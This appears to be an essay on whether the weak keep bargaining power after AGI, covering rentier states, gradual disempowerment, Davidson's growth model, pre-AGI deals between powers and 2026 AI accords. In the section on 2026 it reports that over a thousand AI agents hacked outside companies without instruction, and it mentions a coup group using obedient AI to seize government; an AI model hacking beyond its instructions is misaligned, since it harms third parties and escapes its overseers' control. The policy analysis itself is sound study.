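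The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine use, think that rulers of oil states build welfare systems when they face a credible threat of revolt, and that Oman is a good example. If so, these rulers provided for their people out of fear, whereas rulers elsewhere did so because they needed them. Drago and Laine doubt that this would hold after AGI. A ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them later, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

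Norway looks like an exception, but its government still needs its people despite having plenty of oil money. The country has saved more than $300,000 per person from its oil, and its people live very well. Drago and Laine credit this success to good government, and Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found the oil. But oil supplies only about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Norwegians also staff the police and the army, and they can vote the government out if it treats them badly.

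The claim that the strong treat the weak fairly only when they need or fear them is probably overstated. In Indonesia, the families of informal leaders received fewer benefits than equally poor neighbours, and neither need nor fear obviously explains this. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that where the strong neither need nor fear the weak, fair treatment depends on goodwill, which nobody can count on to last. Even this goes beyond the evidence, since no government has yet managed without human workers and soldiers.

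### Labour, taxes and soldiers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the fullest case for the second premise. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Voting and consumer choice give people some control, but much of their influence comes from the fact that these systems depend on their participation. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. States have extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers.

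Suppose a government spends 10 on a school that raises its pupils' lifetime earnings by 40. At a tax rate of 30 per cent it gets 12 back, so even a government that cared only about revenue would build the school. If AI does all the work the pupils could have done, their earnings don't rise and the government loses the 10 it spent. It may still build the school because parents vote, but revenue no longer gives it a reason to.

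Soldiers and police are a separate check on a government, because they may refuse an order to fire on a crowd or stand aside while somebody else overthrows the government. An automated force might remove both risks. It could also detect a protest movement before it became large enough to matter.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have less and less say over what the economy and the state do. Under absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet even their basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or the state stops serving them. Competition between states could make absolute disempowerment more likely. Drago and Laine suggest that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that did not.

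*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while AI still needed people to mine, repair or guard things, those people would keep some bargaining power, as the tail-enders do while the dam is made of brush.

The premise also applies less to weak countries than to weak citizens. A superpower rarely needs a small country's taxes or soldiers, but it may need its factories, minerals or markets, and AGI could make these more valuable at first. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that if the United States led in AGI, it would have an enormous supply of thinking but would still need workers, machines and raw materials to produce anything physical. Most of those are in other countries. American AI systems might direct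 German workers in German factories, for example. The Germans might keep most of the gains if several American companies competed for the work, but a company with a monopoly could take most of them.

This period might be short. Once robots can build more robots from local materials, the leading country needs much less foreign labor. But some of the robots might be outside the leading country, because foreign factories might have built the first generation and kept many of them.

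### How one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson asked whether a leading country could gain dominance through economic growth alone. Today the relative sizes of economies change slowly. If one country's economy is eight times as large as another's and both grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio stays the same.

AGI might change this by letting countries turn output into more labour. A richer country could build more AI systems and robots, which would make it richer still, so its growth rate would rise with its size. The simplest equation for this is

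Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k sets the pace. At any moment the growth rate is k times current output. Suppose a leader starts with 60 per cent of world output, the rest of the world trades as a single bloc with 40 per cent, and k is 0.001. The leader then begins by growing at 6 per cent a year and the others at 4 per cent.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
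|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

About two months after the last row, the equation gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so growth must slow at some point. In the model, a leader can pull far ahead only if output doubles every couple of years or faster. Davidson finds growth that fast plausible but notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

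Whether a strong country would still need weaker ones depends mainly on trade. If all the other countries traded among themselves, it would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter, so the others could outgrow it if every country got AGI at once. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might pass half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. That figure works if American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's, which would take the ratio from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73 per cent of the total. The share itself cannot rise eightfold from a quarter. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

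No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips are the clearest case. Their production depends on work done in many countries, including that of ASML, the Dutch company that makes essential chip-making machines. Davidson replies that a leading country could withstand a break in trade. If all trade stopped and every country's output fell by two thirds, a country with 60 per cent of world output would still have 60 per cent. It could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually, or threaten to end trade to get terms that kept it ahead.

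That reply assumes that a break hurts everyone equally. Suppose instead that the others cut off only the leader, so that its output fell from 60 to 20 while theirs stayed at 40. The leader would then have a third of world output, and in the same model the others would outgrow it. To work, an embargo would have to come before the leader could make its own chips, and its members would have to stick together while the leader offered each of them a reason to defect. Developing countries managed to stick together at the WTO only after years of failure.

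Davidson was most troubled by the spread of technology. Followers can copy what a leader had to discover, as China and Japan did in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model on training methods from American companies. A leader could try to stop this by banning exports, but its own companies would lose sales, and anyone who bought a robot could take it apart to copy it. He concluded that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. He thought the most likely version was a US-led bloc that withheld AI chips from authoritarian countries.

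A LessWrong comment on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would become rare once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. On that view, even a small country could outgrow the rest if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or embargoed it. This may be right about laboratory secrets, but it does less to answer the problem of robots and factories abroad.

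Partners in a leading bloc would also have reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equal parties can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might reassure the partners, and that a single country doesn't have this worry because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

An economic lead need not be permanent either. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and others could catch up. The leader could prevent that by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the solar system, its temporary lead would become permanent. A ban on claiming space is therefore one of the more valuable protections a long reflection could offer the weak, though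 it would also be one of the larger sacrifices required of the strong.

### What might still restrain a leader

Davidson deliberately left military force out of his model. A country with 2 per cent of world output could still do the leader terrible harm if its missiles can reach the leader's cities, so an economically dominant leader would also need a reliable defence before it could stop fearing weaker countries. The leader might build one, but the others would have reason to stop it before the defence was ready.

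But nuclear threats deter invasion much better than they secure a fair share. A small nuclear power could credibly threaten to retaliate if the leader sent an army, but it would have trouble convincing anyone that it would risk its own destruction because the leader had claimed too many asteroids. Countries without nuclear weapons would have to rely on those that had them.

The fourth premise, that no higher authority exists, is true between great powers. Most of the remedies for capture in villages needed an outsider stronger than the local elite, and a country with most of the world's output would have nobody above it. Courts, elections and rival factions at home could still restrain it. Davidson points out that shutting out other democracies and making everyone poorer would offend many Americans. But he also describes how a small group that staged a coup could use obedient AI systems to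 run the government. Domestic opposition would then do little to protect foreigners. The automation that weakens citizens under the second premise would also remove one of the last protections for other countries.

Leaders may also be generous because they have become rich enough to help others a lot by giving up little. If a leader has 10,000 units of resources and everyone else shares 1, a gift of 100 takes 1 per cent of the leader's resources and makes the others about a hundred times richer. A leader with no rivals could give more easily than one in a close race, because giving would not put it behind anyone.

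I expect some leaders would make such gifts, but the recipients could not stop a later leader from ending them. Even a generous leader's rule would meet the test for rule by the strongest. Abundance also makes only some concessions easy. A leader might lose almost nothing by giving away food or energy, but it could lose its lead by accepting a veto over its most advanced AI.

### Deals made before anyone has won

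Knight's bargaining theory suggests that parties who may become weak should settle the rules before they do. In March 2026 Forethought published a case for great powers doing this. Some good agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win, much as people can buy fire insurance only before a fire. Most people who favour a long reflection want to put off lasting agreements until humanity is wiser, but waiting could rule these agreements out.

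Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

Whether each side should take the deal over the gamble depends on how it values resources. Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase is worth the same to a country, so that going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Going from 1 to 10,000 is four such increases. An even chance of that gain is worth two, so each side would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead, and the deal offers 5,000.

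More generally, a country with probability p of winning values its gamble at

10,000ᵖ

At a 90 per cent chance of winning, that is about 4,000 units, so even the favourite still prefers an even split. At 95 per cent it is about 6,300, and half is no longer enough. The favourite accepts an even split until its chance of winning reaches about 92 per cent, which is surprisingly high.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about values. If a government valued every unit equally, perhaps because it wanted to settle as many planets as possible, the even gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, very slightly more than the deal, so the government would have no reason to sign.

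Uncertainty also does little for a country with a one in a thousand chance of winning, which values its gamble at barely more than 1 unit and so has almost nothing to bargain with. Forethought says that voluntary deals of this kind improve the prospects of all parties and hurt nobody else. That is questionable if the United States and China divide everything between themselves, because together they would have a decisive advantage over about 190 other countries. *law following ai 3*, an earlier essay, mentions a possible deal in which some states give up military AI in return for security assurances from those that keep it. This resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the weaker side kept its promise first.

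The larger problem is that the winner may renege. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that history is full of powerful parties who broke earlier deals. In the example, a winner who breaks the agreement goes from 5,000 units to 10,000. On Forethought's assumption about values, even a 7.5 per cent chance of being reduced to 1 unit would deter it. A government that valued every unit equally would need a chance of about 50 per cent. But the deal is attractive because someone will gain a decisive advantage, and that party will have little reason to honour the deal because the others will have almost no chance of inflicting such a loss.

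Forethought's most direct answer is to prevent that moment. Both powers would grow at the same pace, see each other's strength, and retaliate against small breaches before one could be decisive. This works only if neither can build a decisive weapon in secret. The powers could combine this approach with the AI enforcers that other proposals rely on, or start with a deal that covers only the next 20 years. A short deal is easier to sign, but the side that is stronger when it expires will set the terms of the next one. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that enforcement is possible, but admits that leaders may find the methods too strange to trust.

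### Who set the terms in 2026

AI developers and governments began promising one another restraint in 2026. These promises predate AGI, so they cannot test the argument, but they indicate who sets the terms now.

In July more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies without being instructed to. According to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed him within days.

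The employees had some power because their companies could not easily replace them. If AI systems took over the research, a similar letter would carry much less weight. The executives' endorsements were not binding, and a company that pauses on its own can resume without anyone else's agreement. A joint pause may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product. A Townhall column reports that the industry had asked for an exemption, and opposes granting it.

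The companies also disagreed about what restraint means. Mark Zuckerberg argued that spending most computing power on serving people was safer than spending it on AI that improves itself, and Meta pledged to do so. That definition is reasonable, but it suits a company that already serves billions of people.

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes the accord as a one-page document with no enforceable federal requirements. Each company agreed to keep controls on its own systems, run a safety team, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have a board committee check that problems get fixed. None of these commitments limits how capable a system may be. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but any signatory could stop complying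 without a legal penalty.

The signatories may still comply to avoid stricter rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies (with SpaceX in xAI's place) set dates. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form a monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a board committee should aim to review compliance by the same day. These dates make it easier to notice if a company drops out. The government is formally far stronger than the companies, but IANS notes that it depends on them to assess their own systems, which weakens its threat of stricter rules.

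In a separate arrangement, the United States and China agreed after their September summit in Washington to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other of serious incidents.

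Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting Xi's view that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

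Either government could abandon these understandings. Each gives up little by keeping them, because neither has an obvious wish to let machines start a war and, according to Bessent, the competition for AI supremacy will continue. He also said American companies needed to keep their lead. So the two strongest states have agreed to limit one dangerous use of AI while the stronger of them works to stay ahead.

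A two-sided dialogue excludes other countries, and a global agreement would be the obvious way to give them a vote. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination between China and the United States, which would not give smaller states a vote either.

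An American rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad took effect that same day. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. China objected and threatened countermeasures.

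| Arrangement | Who set the terms | Who could leave or change it | Who had no part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to slow down | Employees and executives of AI companies | Each company, for itself | Governments and the public |
| White House accord | The administration, with the companies' advice | Any signatory, without legal penalty | Other developers and other countries |
| US–China dialogue and military understanding | The two governments | Either government | Every other country |
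| November chip rule | The US government | The US government | The five countries whose imports need licences |

For now, the United States uses its control of chips to restrain other countries, although chip control was supposed to be one of the things that might let others restrain the leader. The five countries could gain some bargaining power if a second supplier competed to sell them chips. China is trying to build its own, but Bessent, who has an interest in saying so, thinks it is probably many years behind. Until it catches up, a Brazilian company that wants large numbers of the best chips will need an American licence.
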